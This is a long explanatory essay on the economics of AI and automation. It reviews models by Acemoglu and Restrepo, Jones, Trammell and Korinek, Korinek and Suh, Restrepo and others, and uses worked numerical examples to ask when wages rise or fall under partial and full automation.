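These figures show how much automation alone would have changed wages and incomes. Other technology improved over the same years, and automation accounts for only about a tenth of the productivity growth in that period. The figures probably overstate automation's real effect. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that wider markups, for example, may have caused part of the fall in labour's share. In the data, pay also contributed much more to the rise in top incomes than it does in the model.

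By three measures, the return on American business capital rose by 1 to 2 percentage points between 1970 and 2020. This fits the model, though wider markups or lower taxes on capital would also have raised returns. The rate on safe assets such as government bonds fell by about 3 points between 1960 and 2020, but this doesn't contradict the model, because businesses invest in buildings and machines rather than bonds. Wealthy investors often borrow at the safe rate to buy business assets, so the lower rate increased their returns.

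In the model, a 1-percentage-point rise in the return increases the supply of capital by roughly 50% in the long run, and Moll and colleagues argue that most evidence points to a weaker response. Assuming perfectly elastic supply is therefore risky when the productivity gain is small. A rise in the return is less likely to offset a larger gain. If automation made the same economy 10% more productive, the return would have to rise by more than 3 percentage points before the average wage fell.

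### What can still go wrong when the average rises

Even if every condition holds, the first result guarantees only a higher average. Some groups can lose badly, as Britain's handloom weavers did. Caselli and Manning's average includes people whose skills have become worthless, counting them as earning nothing. Suppose 100 workers each earn 1. If new machines leave 60 of them with no pay and raise the pay of the other 40 to 3 each, the average wage rises by 20%.

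The third result offers more protection, but it assumes that people can choose their occupation freely. Caselli and Manning have in mind people at the start of their careers, and they consider free choice a reasonable approximation because employment in different occupations has changed enormously over time while relative pay has changed fairly little. But relative pay can also stay steady because young people avoid a declining trade, which does not help a 50-year-old already working in it.

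When some workers lose, the government could compensate them by taxing the workers who gain. In the model, the number of workers of each type is fixed, so the tax would not discourage anyone from working, and the government would not need to tax robots. Caselli and Manning warn that this could be politically difficult, especially if the winners and losers live in different countries. A tax on wages would also be harder to design if it discouraged people from training for well-paid jobs.

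In the model, everybody also faces the same consumer price index, although households spend different shares of their budgets on each good. For a group whose pay has hardly changed, this difference could determine whether it gains or loses.

Finally, comparing steady states doesn't show how long the change between them takes. Wages could fall for decades while savers build up the capital that will eventually raise them, much as in Allen's model of Engels' pause. A worker who loses a job at the beginning may retire or die before wages recover.

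## AI that automates some tasks: how much cheaper must its output become?

Even when better machines raise the average wage, what happens to the people they replace depends partly on how much money the machines save.

### Displacement, productivity and "so-so" machines

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the displacement effect lowers the demand for labour, because people no longer do that task. The productivity effect raises it, because making shirts more cheaply increases output, and the remaining tasks still need people.

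Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of income. In this model, automation always lowers labour's share within an industry, so total wages rise only if output grows enough to outweigh that fall.

A machine that is barely cheaper than a worker displaces as many people as a much cheaper one but hardly increases output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and consider them the main threat to wages. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced staff although most people think it works badly.

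The same machine can be so-so in one country and brilliant in another, because the saving depends on local wages. If it does an hour's work for $11, it saves 63% where workers earn $30 an hour, but only 8% where they earn $12. This might explain why robots seem to have done less harm to workers in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where factory workers were scarce, than in the United States.

New technology also creates tasks for people, such as programming or repairing the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how these effects changed American wages, measured as total private-sector pay per head of population:

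| Percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| New tasks | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per head | +2.5 | +1.33 |

Displacement sped up after 1987, but slower productivity growth did more to hold back pay. This pattern is consistent with so-so automation, though other causes could produce it too. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not observe the tasks directly. They counted an unexplained fall in an industry's labour share as displacement and an unexplained rise as new tasks, so a fall caused by wider markups would also be counted as displacement.

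### The wage equation

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, turn this into an equation for the pay of each group of workers. For small changes:

% change in a group's real wage = (% change in output − D) ÷ λ

D, the displacement effect, is the percentage of the group's tasks, by value, that machines take over. The productivity effect is the change in output. λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how readily firms use more of one task and less of another when their relative cost changes. Wages are more sensitive when λ is low, because firms have little use for extra workers in the tasks that remain.

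A second equation determines how much output grows. Under the conditions of Caselli and Manning's proof, the total gain in wages equals the cost saved on the automated tasks. When λ is 1, the two equations combine into:

% change in the displaced group's wage = D × [q × (1 + π) − 1]

Here q is the group's share of all wages before automation, and π is the cost saving, measured as the natural logarithm of the worker's cost divided by the machine's. Suppose clerks earn half of all wages and cannot do other work. The table shows what happens for each 1% of their tasks that machines take over:

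| Machine's cost as a share of a clerk's | Clerks' real wage | Other workers' real wage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.47% | +0.53% | +0.03% |
| 50% | −0.15% | +0.85% | +0.35% |
| 10% | +0.65% | +1.65% | +1.15% |

The clerks break even when the machine costs about 37% as much as they do. A smaller group needs a much bigger saving, because only its members are displaced while everyone shares the extra output. If clerks earned a quarter of all wages, the machine would have to cost less than 5% as much as a clerk. If they earned a tenth, it would have to cost less than about 0.01% as much. If λ is 0.5, even clerks who earn half of all wages lose, no matter how cheap the machine is.

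These figures assume that clerks compete only with each other. In reality, some would take jobs from other workers, spreading the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

To see how wages have responded in practice, they compared 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% more new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5%. As with the Prussian counties, these comparisons miss any change that all groups shared, so they don't show how far anyone's real wage fell.

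### The case for machines that win by a mile

The economist Benjamin Jones drew a hopeful conclusion from similar reasoning in AI Frontiers in March 2026. If AI is going to beat people at a task, he wrote, "let's hope it beats us by a mile". A machine that is far better than people makes its output very cheap, so buyers have more to spend on what machines still do badly. Most of the money then goes to these bottleneck tasks, which people do.

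Computing is his main example. A person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers. In that time a smartphone can do 500 billion such calculations for about a five-thousandth of what the person's minute costs, so each calculation is about 2.5 quadrillion times cheaper. Computers are now everywhere, yet American businesses have never spent much more than 4% of GDP on computer equipment and software, and households spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computers.

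Restaurant work has changed little in decades, but cooks and waiters earn far more than they used to. The economist William Baumol explained why with the example of a string quartet, which Danco (2025) retells in *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*. A quartet needs as many musicians as it did a century ago. If factories double both output per worker and pay, concert halls have to raise musicians' pay or lose them to better-paid work. Tickets then become more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

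A small example shows how much workers could gain. Suppose people buy written reports and home repairs in equal numbers, and each takes one hour of labour. An hour's pay then buys half a pair, a pair being one report and one repair. Now AI makes a report at a cost of c hours' pay, while a repair still takes an hour. A pair costs 1 + c hours, so an hour's pay buys 1/(1 + c) pairs:

| Cost of a report (c) | Pairs bought with an hour's pay | Share of spending on reports |
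|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |

Slightly better AI raises the real wage by 5%, and much better AI raises it by 82%. The wage can't more than double, however cheap reports become, because every pair still includes an hour of repair work. By the time c falls to 0.1, most of the possible gain has occurred and the price of a repair has risen from one report to ten, a simple example of Baumol's cost disease.

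Spending moves to repairs in this example only because people want the two goods in fixed proportions. If cheap reports led people to buy so many that they spent more on reports in total, as happened with cotton cloth in the early nineteenth century, more of their money would go to the machines. The same would happen if people could replace a repair with a report, for instance by following written instructions.

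The price of running an AI model can also be a poor guide to c. If a report costs a few cents to generate but someone spends 50 minutes checking it, c is still above 0.8. AI could therefore remain a so-so technology even if it were nearly free to run, until people trust its work enough to stop checking it.

### Do slightly better machines harm workers?

In the table, workers gain even when c is 0.9, though less than they would from better AI. But Jones warns that AI only marginally better than people could leave workers worse off, by taking jobs without lowering prices much. A podcast description on KQED's website calls mediocre AI the one "nightmare scenario" in his account. Given the table's results, slightly better machines would harm workers only if something else also went wrong.

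There may be too few machines to meet the demand for reports. People then still write the rest, and the price of a report stays at one hour's pay. The machines' owners keep the saving, and the worker, who still gets half a pair, neither gains nor loses.

Workers can lose if AI also makes something else more expensive. Suppose a repair takes 0.8 hours of labour and electricity worth 0.2 hours' pay. If AI uses enough electricity to double its price, a repair costs 1.2 hours' pay. If a report costs 0.9 hours' pay, a report and a repair together cost 2.1, and an hour's pay buys only 0.48 pairs. If a report costs 0.1, an hour's pay buys 0.77 pairs. In this case, Jones is right that slightly better AI is harmful and much better AI is not. The rising return on capital in Moll and colleagues' model can harm workers in a similar way.

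The other possibility is that workers can't change trade. Suppose 50 people can only write reports and another 50 can do repairs. The writers cannot charge more than AI does, so an hour of their work earns at most c hours of a repairer's pay:

| Cost of a report (c) | Pairs an hour of repair work buys | Most that an hour of writing buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

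The argument for much better machines is exactly wrong for these writers, who lose about 5% of their income if AI is slightly better than they are and 82% if it is ten times cheaper. The country doesn't get richer either, because 50 people can do only 50 repairs an hour, which limits output to 50 pairs. AI only moves income from writers to repairers. If the writers could learn to do repairs, the same 100 people could produce 91 pairs an hour when c is 0.1, so retraining becomes more valuable when AI is much better.

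Jackson and Kanik (2026) reach a similar result in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. In their model, some workers compete directly with AI, others help build it, and the rest, such as nurses, do neither. As AI improves, its price falls, and so does the pay of the workers who compete with it. The pay of workers like nurses rises in line with GDP, and the pay of AI builders rises faster.

Jackson and Kanik also calculate the tax rate on AI builders that would let displaced workers keep consuming as much as before. As AI improves, this rate first rises because displaced workers lose more. It then falls, even though their losses are larger, because the builders have become so much richer that a lower rate covers them.

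The effect on pay also depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that removing the simple parts of a job leaves work that fewer people can do, which raises pay for the experts who remain. Removing the hardest parts lets more people do the job, and their competition tends to lower pay. If AI diagnosed faults perfectly, many more people might be able to do repairs. The writers in the example would find it easier to become repairers, but experienced repairers would earn less than the table shows.

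### A smaller share of a larger income

Jones also worries that marginally better machines would take a larger share of GDP and leave less for workers. But as in the example with Simon's equation, the wage can rise while labour's share falls. According to official figures, labour's share of American income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. If output per hour had risen by about 16% over that period, that would have been enough to keep pay from falling.

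Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that labour's falling share of income has raised wages. They prove that, with competition and constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per hour of work. When workers have a lot of capital, methods that rely more on capital can raise output by more than they reduce labour's share. Further automation raises wages as long as labour's share is above the wage-maximising level.

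They estimate that labour's share is too high in this sense in all twelve rich countries they studied. For the United States, a 1% fall in the share goes with a wage about 2.4% higher, and they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share. In the other eleven countries, labour's share rose slightly after 1995, and they estimate that this held wages back.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital, which is a serious weakness. In their equation, a change in labour's share leaves output unchanged when there is exactly one unit of capital for each hour of work. They measure capital in dollars, so this happens at $1 of capital per hour. Their American result implies an average of about $180 per hour, far above that level, so in the equation, relying more on capital raises output a great deal.

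Measuring capital in thousands of dollars would move the neutral point to $1,000 an hour. In the simplest version of the equation, a 1% fall in labour's share would then lower wages by about 2%. There is no economic reason to prefer one unit to the other, so the estimates are weak evidence that more automation would raise pay.

Autor and Kausik also assume that technology or investment caused the fall in labour's share. They acknowledge that if firms instead used market power to keep more of the income, the fall would lower wages directly.

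### Wages that rise and then fall

Automation could also raise wages at first and lower them later. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Kording and Marinescu (2025), shows how. It divides the economy into "intelligence" work, which people could do remotely, and physical work, which includes surgery and classroom teaching as well as construction. As AI takes over more of the intelligence tasks, displaced workers move to physical work.

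Intellectual and physical work depend on each other, so extra intelligence adds less and less without more physical work. In Penn Today's example, a cleverer person might restack books faster, but moving them by hand still takes a minimum amount of time.

Automation pushes wages up by making intelligence work more productive, which raises output and the demand for labour. It also pushes them down by crowding workers into physical jobs, where they share a fixed number of tools, vehicles and buildings. In Kording and Marinescu's main simulation, which keeps the amount of AI fixed, the upward effect is stronger at first and the downward effect is stronger later.

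A simplified version with invented numbers shows the pattern. Buyers spend half their money on each kind of work, and owners of physical capital receive 30% of what buyers spend on physical work. The amount of AI stays the same throughout. The wage, like output, starts at 100 and changes with output multiplied by labour's share:

| Intelligence tasks automated | Output | Labour share | Wage | Wage with half as much AI |
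|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 85% | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 175 | 70% | 144 | 130 |
| 60% | 241 | 55% | 156 | 127 |
| 80% | 279 | 45% | 148 | 112 |
| All | 308 | 35% | 127 | 90 |

Workers gain from automation in the first half of this table but later lose much of what they gained, so their early gains are a poor guide to how they end up. With half as much AI, they end up 10% worse off than at the start. If the amount of AI grew eightfold by the end, the wage would reach about 359 and would not have to fall on the way.

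Kording and Marinescu find something similar when the amount of AI in their model grows. If it doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off. If it doubles every two years, and intelligence work can easily replace physical work, wages still rise and then fall. Abundant AI helps workers in this model, as Jones argues, provided they can move into physical jobs. More physical capital would also help, by giving these workers more to work with.

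In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people employed in intelligence work is falling, so a fall in that share is an early warning. It does not prove that wages will drop, because output may be growing fast enough to prevent it.

The evidence that extra intelligence soon stops adding much is less convincing. Kording and Marinescu cite a Danish study in which chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, and a 2024 American survey in which users reported saving 5.4%. Both covered early chatbots that assisted workers, but AI agents can now complete many long tasks alone. These small savings may have reflected the limits of those chatbots more than any limit on the value of intelligence.

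### How long does a bottleneck last?

Jones's argument works only while people still do the bottleneck tasks. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) describe wages as the result of a race between automation and capital accumulation. They find that wages may keep rising forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) are less optimistic in *Data-Driven Automation*, because in their model work produces the data that trains AI. When the economy cannot do without a bottleneck task, it has to keep doing more of that task, which generates the data that eventually lets machines take it over. If tasks depend on each other strongly enough, machines end up doing almost all of them, and wages rise at first and then stagnate. If one task can easily replace another, automation stops partway and wages keep growing. Bottlenecks therefore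 help workers while AI's abilities stay the same, but can hurt them in the long run by attracting automation. Britain's handloom weavers may be an early example, if Allen is right that their high pay made the power loom worth inventing.

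## AI that automates all work: what happens to wages when goods are nearly free

If machines take over every bottleneck task, workers have no protected work left to move into. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, defines full automation as a state in which AI and robots can make everything people consume without human help, and for less than the human labor involved costs today.

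In almost every economic model, output would rise enormously if AI automated all work. Machines could build more machines, so the number of workers would no longer limit growth. If each machine could build half of another one every year, and owners used their machines only for this, there would be nearly 58 times as many after ten years. Labour's share of income would also shrink in these models, because machines would come to do far more of the work than people.

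These two effects could raise or lower the wage, which equals output per worker multiplied by labour's share. Suppose output per worker is 100 and workers receive 60% of it, so the wage is 60. If output per worker then rises a hundredfold and labour's share falls to 1%, the wage rises to 100. If the share falls to 0.3% instead, the wage drops to 30.

### Helped, replaced or crowded out

The wage depends partly on how easily machines can replace people. Today capital and labour are gross complements, so extra factories with nobody to run them would soon add very little output. Under full automation the two become gross substitutes, so machines can keep raising output even if nobody works. People may still make the machines a little more productive. If they don't, and a fixed amount of machinery can always replace a worker, capital and labour are perfect substitutes.

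Returns to scale matter too. Doubling every worker and machine might more than double output, because everybody could specialise more. It might also less than double it, because nobody can double the land. The table uses Trammell's formulas, with one worker and different amounts of machinery, M:

| Case | Output | Wage, M = 1 | Wage, M = 100 | Wage, M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes, constant returns | (√M + 1)² | 2 | 11 | 101 |
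| Perfect substitutes, constant returns | M + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect substitutes, increasing returns | (M + 1)² | 2 | 101 | 10,001 |
| Perfect substitutes, decreasing returns | √(M + 1) | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Workers earn what they add to output, except under increasing returns, where they earn half of it because paying every input what it adds would cost more than the whole output. Labour's share falls towards zero in all four cases, including the two in which the wage rises. If capital and labour are gross substitutes and returns are decreasing, the wage can rise or fall.

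*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough tools and buildings for the larger population. If the newcomers have different skills, existing workers gain as a group, although some may lose.

Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity can do a person's work, it becomes valuable and its owner will earn a lot from it. That income need not come out of the worker's pay. People often doubt that anyone would hire them when a robot can do the same work for the price of that electricity, but this intuition comes from single trades, where cheap robots do lower wages because buyers want only so much of one product. For wages to fall in every trade at once, something else has to be scarce.

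In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a model of ageing societies, AI raises output per worker however easily it replaces people. But the wage rises only if AI and labour are complements, as in the main version of the model, and it falls if they are perfect substitutes. Constant returns therefore do not guarantee that the wage stays the same when AI is a perfect substitute for labour.

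### What it takes to build a robot

One reason is that robots compete with tools for capital. In another of Trammell's models, firms can use capital as tools, which make workers more productive, or as robots, which do the same work as people and need the same tools. With a capital share of one third, output per person is:

Y = T^(1/3) × N^(2/3)

T is the amount of tools and N is the number of workers, human and robot, both per person. A robot takes 1/R units of effective capital, which means capital adjusted for its productivity. The economy then goes through these steps as capital accumulates:

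1. While capital is scarce, all of it is more useful as tools. The wage is two-thirds of the cube root of effective capital per worker, so it rises as people save.
2. Once effective capital per worker exceeds 1/(2R), one more robot adds more to output than the tools that firms could have made from the same capital.
3. From then on, firms build robots and tools together, so that every worker, human or robot, always has 1/(2R) units of tools. The wage stays at (1/(3R))^(1/3) × (2/3)^(2/3).

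The table compares cheap robots, which each take one unit of capital (R = 1), with expensive robots, which each take 27 (R = 1/27). Cheap robots become worth building when effective capital per worker exceeds 0.5, and expensive robots when it exceeds 13.5.

| Effective capital per worker | Wage without robots | Wage with cheap robots | Wage with expensive robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
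| 4 | 1.06 | 0.53 | 1.06 |
| 13.5 | 1.59 | 0.53 | 1.59 |
| 108 | 3.17 | 0.53 | 1.59 |

Workers are three times as well off if robots are expensive, even though the country is much poorer. With 108 units of capital per worker, output per person is about 58 if robots are cheap and 8 if they are expensive, but workers receive less than 1% of output in the first case and 20% in the second.

If robots are available from the start and their cost stays the same, the wage stops rising but never falls. But if cheap robots are invented when the country already has 4 units of capital per worker, firms turn most of their tools into robots, and the wage halves from 1.06 to 0.53. Caselli and Manning's proof doesn't rule this out, because the return on capital quadruples, much as in the exception Simon allowed for. Saving more cannot bring the return back down, because new capital can now include the robots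 needed to work with it.

Trammell and Korinek use nearly the same model to show that full automation could arrive without any breakthrough in robotics. If a machine that can do all human work is possible at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Wages can keep growing after that if general productivity grows quickly enough. With a capital share of one third, it has to grow more than a third as fast as robots improve.

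### Robots that don't need people's tools

Workers can also lose when robots work without people. Suppose one part of the economy uses only robots, and another combines workers with tools. Owners move capital between the two until it earns the same return in both. When robots improve, owners shift capital from tools to robots, which leaves each worker with fewer tools. Trammell and Korinek call this kind of technology "labor-depleting".

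If the capital share is one third in the part of production that uses workers, making robots four times as productive removes seven-eighths of the workers' tools and halves their wage. Another fourfold improvement halves it again. This happens even though returns are constant and capital and labour are gross substitutes, a combination that raised wages in the first table. Trammell thinks economists in particular tend to overlook this possibility because they are used to treating capital as one thing.

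In this example, wages rise only if the technology that helps workers improves more than half as fast as the robots. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on improving capital once labour no longer holds back growth, which would make this condition hard to meet.

### Korinek and Suh's scenarios

Korinek and Suh study the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simplest first. As machines take over more tasks, the available capital is spread across more of them, while people crowd into the rest.

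Labour stays scarce, and therefore well paid, as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, this lasts until machines do ten-elevenths (about 91%) of all tasks. When tasks depend heavily on one another, the wage can rise to nearly seven times its original level. It can then fall by about 85% from that peak as the automated share of tasks goes from 83% to 91%, and the earlier rise would give workers little warning.

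Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise by about 2% a year, like output |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
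| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last scenario because investment adds capital until labour is scarce again, and people return to doing only the work that machines cannot. The speed of automation matters for the same reason. With their numbers, if some tasks always remain, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. In a related model, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), workers' total income near full automation depends on whether AI raises the productivity of the remaining human work faster than that work disappears.

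In both AGI scenarios, the economy ends up growing by 18% a year, while the wage stays at 0.5. Korinek and Suh's starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.40, so workers end up earning about 64% less than they did at the start.

Trammell objects that this final wage has no firm basis. Korinek and Suh choose a formula that fits today's economy, then change it until capital and labour are perfect substitutes. Many formulas fit today's economy equally well but lead to different wages after full automation. One version that Trammell and Korinek describe includes an arbitrary number that doesn't affect any present-day figure. Setting it to 2 instead of 1 would quadruple the final wage, from 0.5 to 2.0, leaving workers better off than at the start. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed the original choice had no particular justification.

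The objection is convincing. The low wage in Korinek and Suh's model comes from assuming that one unit of capital, which costs less than nine months' pay at the starting wage, can replace a worker at any task machines can do. A machine that cheap would lower wages in Trammell's robot model as well. The rise and fall of wages during automation is a more reliable warning than their final level, though Trammell and Korinek point out that even the fall depends on how the last stages of automation happen.

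### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, makes the cost of replacing a person the centre of the theory. With enough computing power, AI in this model can do any kind of work, including physical work with the help of machinery. But computing power is limited, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses. In the long run:

wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the worker's job

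Suppose AI needs 1 unit of computing to replace an hour of a worker's report writing and 20 units to replace an hour of the same worker's repair work. If a unit of computing can produce goods worth $2, the worker earns most by doing repairs, at $40 an hour. The wage stays there however much computing the economy builds, because each unit still produces $2 worth of goods. If total computing grows to a thousand times the amount needed to replace every worker, labour's share of income falls to about 0.1%.

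Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth depends on, from supplementary work, which people value but the economy can grow without. Producing energy is a likely bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep doing some supplementary work, but only because it pays less than the computing needed to automate it would cost.

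The formula gives little indication of the actual wage without an estimate of how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, while Trammell and Korinek use 10^15. At a given price of computing, the highest estimate implies a wage a thousand times the lowest. The choice of estimate also affects the timing. Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, using the lowest estimate and assuming software as efficient as the brain. The total has been doubling about every ten months, and at that rate it would reach a billion in about five and a half years. With the highest estimate, it would take nearly 14 years.

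Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than they were before computers could do any work. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make 1% of the old output, assuming constant returns. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, in a competitive economy they would already be working there. Wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

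The proof is sound, but Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that it compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. They consider the gains to workers "much less assured". In Restrepo's own model, total wages can drop suddenly during the transition if AI learns new tasks when computing is plentiful. If computing is scarce, total wages rise throughout, although workers in particular trades can still lose for a while.

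A worker's pay can also fall a long way before it reaches the cost of a machine. Until AI can do a worker's most difficult tasks, the worker earns extra because few people have the skill. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain in *Organizing Intelligence* that AI removes this advantage because a firm can always run another copy. In their hypothetical economy, coders and writers each earn about 4.15 before AI arrives, and running a copy costs 1. Once AI arrives, a worker with exactly its abilities would be worth only 1.

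Their model, published by Google DeepMind, gives some hope to people who are good at making teams work. Its two coordinators are bad at both coding and writing, but they earn 2.41 because they make everyone else more productive. Current AI agents coordinate poorly, which might preserve this kind of work until AI becomes better at coordination too.

### What an hour of work buys when everything is cheap

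The most popular argument against a collapse in wages is comparative advantage. Everyone is relatively good at something, so people can gain from trading with machines that are better at everything. In a footnote to the AI Frontiers article, Benjamin Jones gives the example of a shoemaker. Machines push down the price of shoes, so the shoemaker earns less. But machines also push down other prices, so an hour of work might still buy plenty.

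The example is partly right. Suppose a person can make one pair of shoes or one loaf of bread in an hour. A machine that costs $1 an hour can make 100 pairs or 20 loaves, so shoes sell for 1 cent and bread for 5 cents, ignoring materials. A person who bakes earns only 5 cents an hour, but that buys one loaf, as before, or five pairs of shoes instead of one. A person who can only make shoes earns 1 cent, which buys a fifth of a loaf instead of the whole loaf a pair of shoes used to buy. The argument depends on people being able to switch to the work they do best relative to the machine.

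What wages can buy also depends on materials staying cheap. Suppose a loaf sells for 10 cents, of which 5 cents is grain, and a baker earns 5 cents an hour, enough for half a loaf. If the owners of machines want the wheat fields for data centres and the grain rises to 45 cents, the loaf costs 50 cents. The baker is as productive as before, but an hour's pay now buys only a tenth of a loaf.

Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a newsletter article reposted in 2026, explains why firms might still hire people. Suppose a certain amount of computing can provide either $1,000 worth of medical care or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor provides only $200 worth of care in the same time, but using the computing for medical care would mean giving up $2,000 worth of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the care to the human.

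This shows that the doctor has a job, but the job may not pay well. Patients will pay at most $200 for the doctor's care, because that is all it is worth to them. If the country builds so much computing power that the next unit is worth only $500 in engineering, AI will do medical work too. An AI appointment would then cost $500, and a human one, which is a fifth as good, would sell for at most $100.

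The article's author, Noah Smith, replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and richer people would keep finding more valuable uses for it. If so, the cost of taking AI away from its best use would rise without limit. But in Restrepo's model, the price of computing settles at a fixed level no matter how rich the economy becomes, because AI expands all the essential kinds of work together. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a very large country may produce everything and set the prices that a tiny trading partner has to accept.

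Comparative advantage does not set a minimum for wages either. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Farmers replaced their horses, for example, even though horses were relatively good at ploughing.

### Work that people want from people

Some jobs, such as performing at concerts, may survive because customers want a human to do them. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Trammell, Forethought, 2026) shows how even a weak preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high.

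Suppose machine-made goods can provide at most ten units of satisfaction, and human performances at most one. The more people have of either, the less satisfaction they get from having more. If machine-made goods multiply while the supply of performances stays the same, eventually nobody will pay much for more goods. In Trammell's formula, with one unit of performances per person, performers receive 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five, and 99% when there are ten.

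Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen. Labour's share would stay low if people spent their money on other scarce things, such as natural beaches, or kept wanting more of something machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Going to a concert also takes time that people could spend on other entertainment, which machines may have made far better. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up only 1.1% of American GDP, and pay in the sector amounts to less than 0.6%.

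Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs" that society decides to keep for humans, such as priests and judges. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything, but it would be hard to keep that many. The typical worker would also gain very little if a few famous performers earned most of the income from such work.

### When people and machines need the same land and energy

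Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil warn in *Life after work* (2025) that full automation could push wages below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to live. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to achieve full automation as soon as possible, and they expect income from investments and governments to make most people much richer anyway. Matthew Barnett argues that wages could fall this low because robots would be perfect substitutes for human workers and their number can grow far faster than the supply of land and energy. Each worker, human or robot, would then have less land and energy to work with, leading to decreasing returns, where each additional worker adds less output.

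How far wages would fall depends on how important those inputs are. Suppose land and natural resources always receive 5% of income, technology stays the same, and the economy goes from no robots to 1,000 for each person. The wage falls by about 29%. If the resource share is 20%, it falls by about 75%. The losses would be larger if the share grew as resources became scarcer, which would happen if machines could not easily be substituted for land or energy.

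Wages can stop rising if even a small share of income goes to resources in fixed supply. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise for ever, but when they add a fixed factor that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25. Eventually the wage only covers the wear on a machine that could replace the worker, plus the return the machine's owner demands. With their figures, this wage is 0.14, compared with 0.5 after full automation in the version without the fixed factor.

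Cheap goods are little help if food and housing need the same scarce inputs as the machines. Suppose a worker's pay falls by 90%, from $1,000 a week to $100. The worker used to spend 40% of it on food, housing and energy and 60% on everything else, and everything else has become 99% cheaper:

| Price of food, housing and energy | Cost of the old basket | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| Falls 99% | $10 | 10 times as high |
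| Falls 90% | $46 | 2.2 times as high |
| Stays the same | $406 | Down 75% |
| Doubles | $806 | Down 88% |

The worker breaks even only if food, housing and energy become about 76% cheaper. Making everything else free would hardly change the third row, because those goods already cost almost nothing. A worker in that position might have unlimited films and software but could afford only a quarter of the food, housing and heating they used to buy. Britain's handloom weavers faced the same problem when cloth was cheap and bread was expensive.

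Wages do not seem likely to fall this low soon, because natural resources are not yet very scarce. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5%, with no clear sign of a rise. Sunlight brings more than 5,000 times as much energy to the earth's surface as people use. The rare earth metals in electronics exist in low concentrations all over the world, so people could extract more of them with enough energy. AI could also help increase the energy supply and grow food on less land. But this only shows what is physically possible. Power stations and grids may take much longer to build than robots, and rents and food prices could rise sharply in the meantime.

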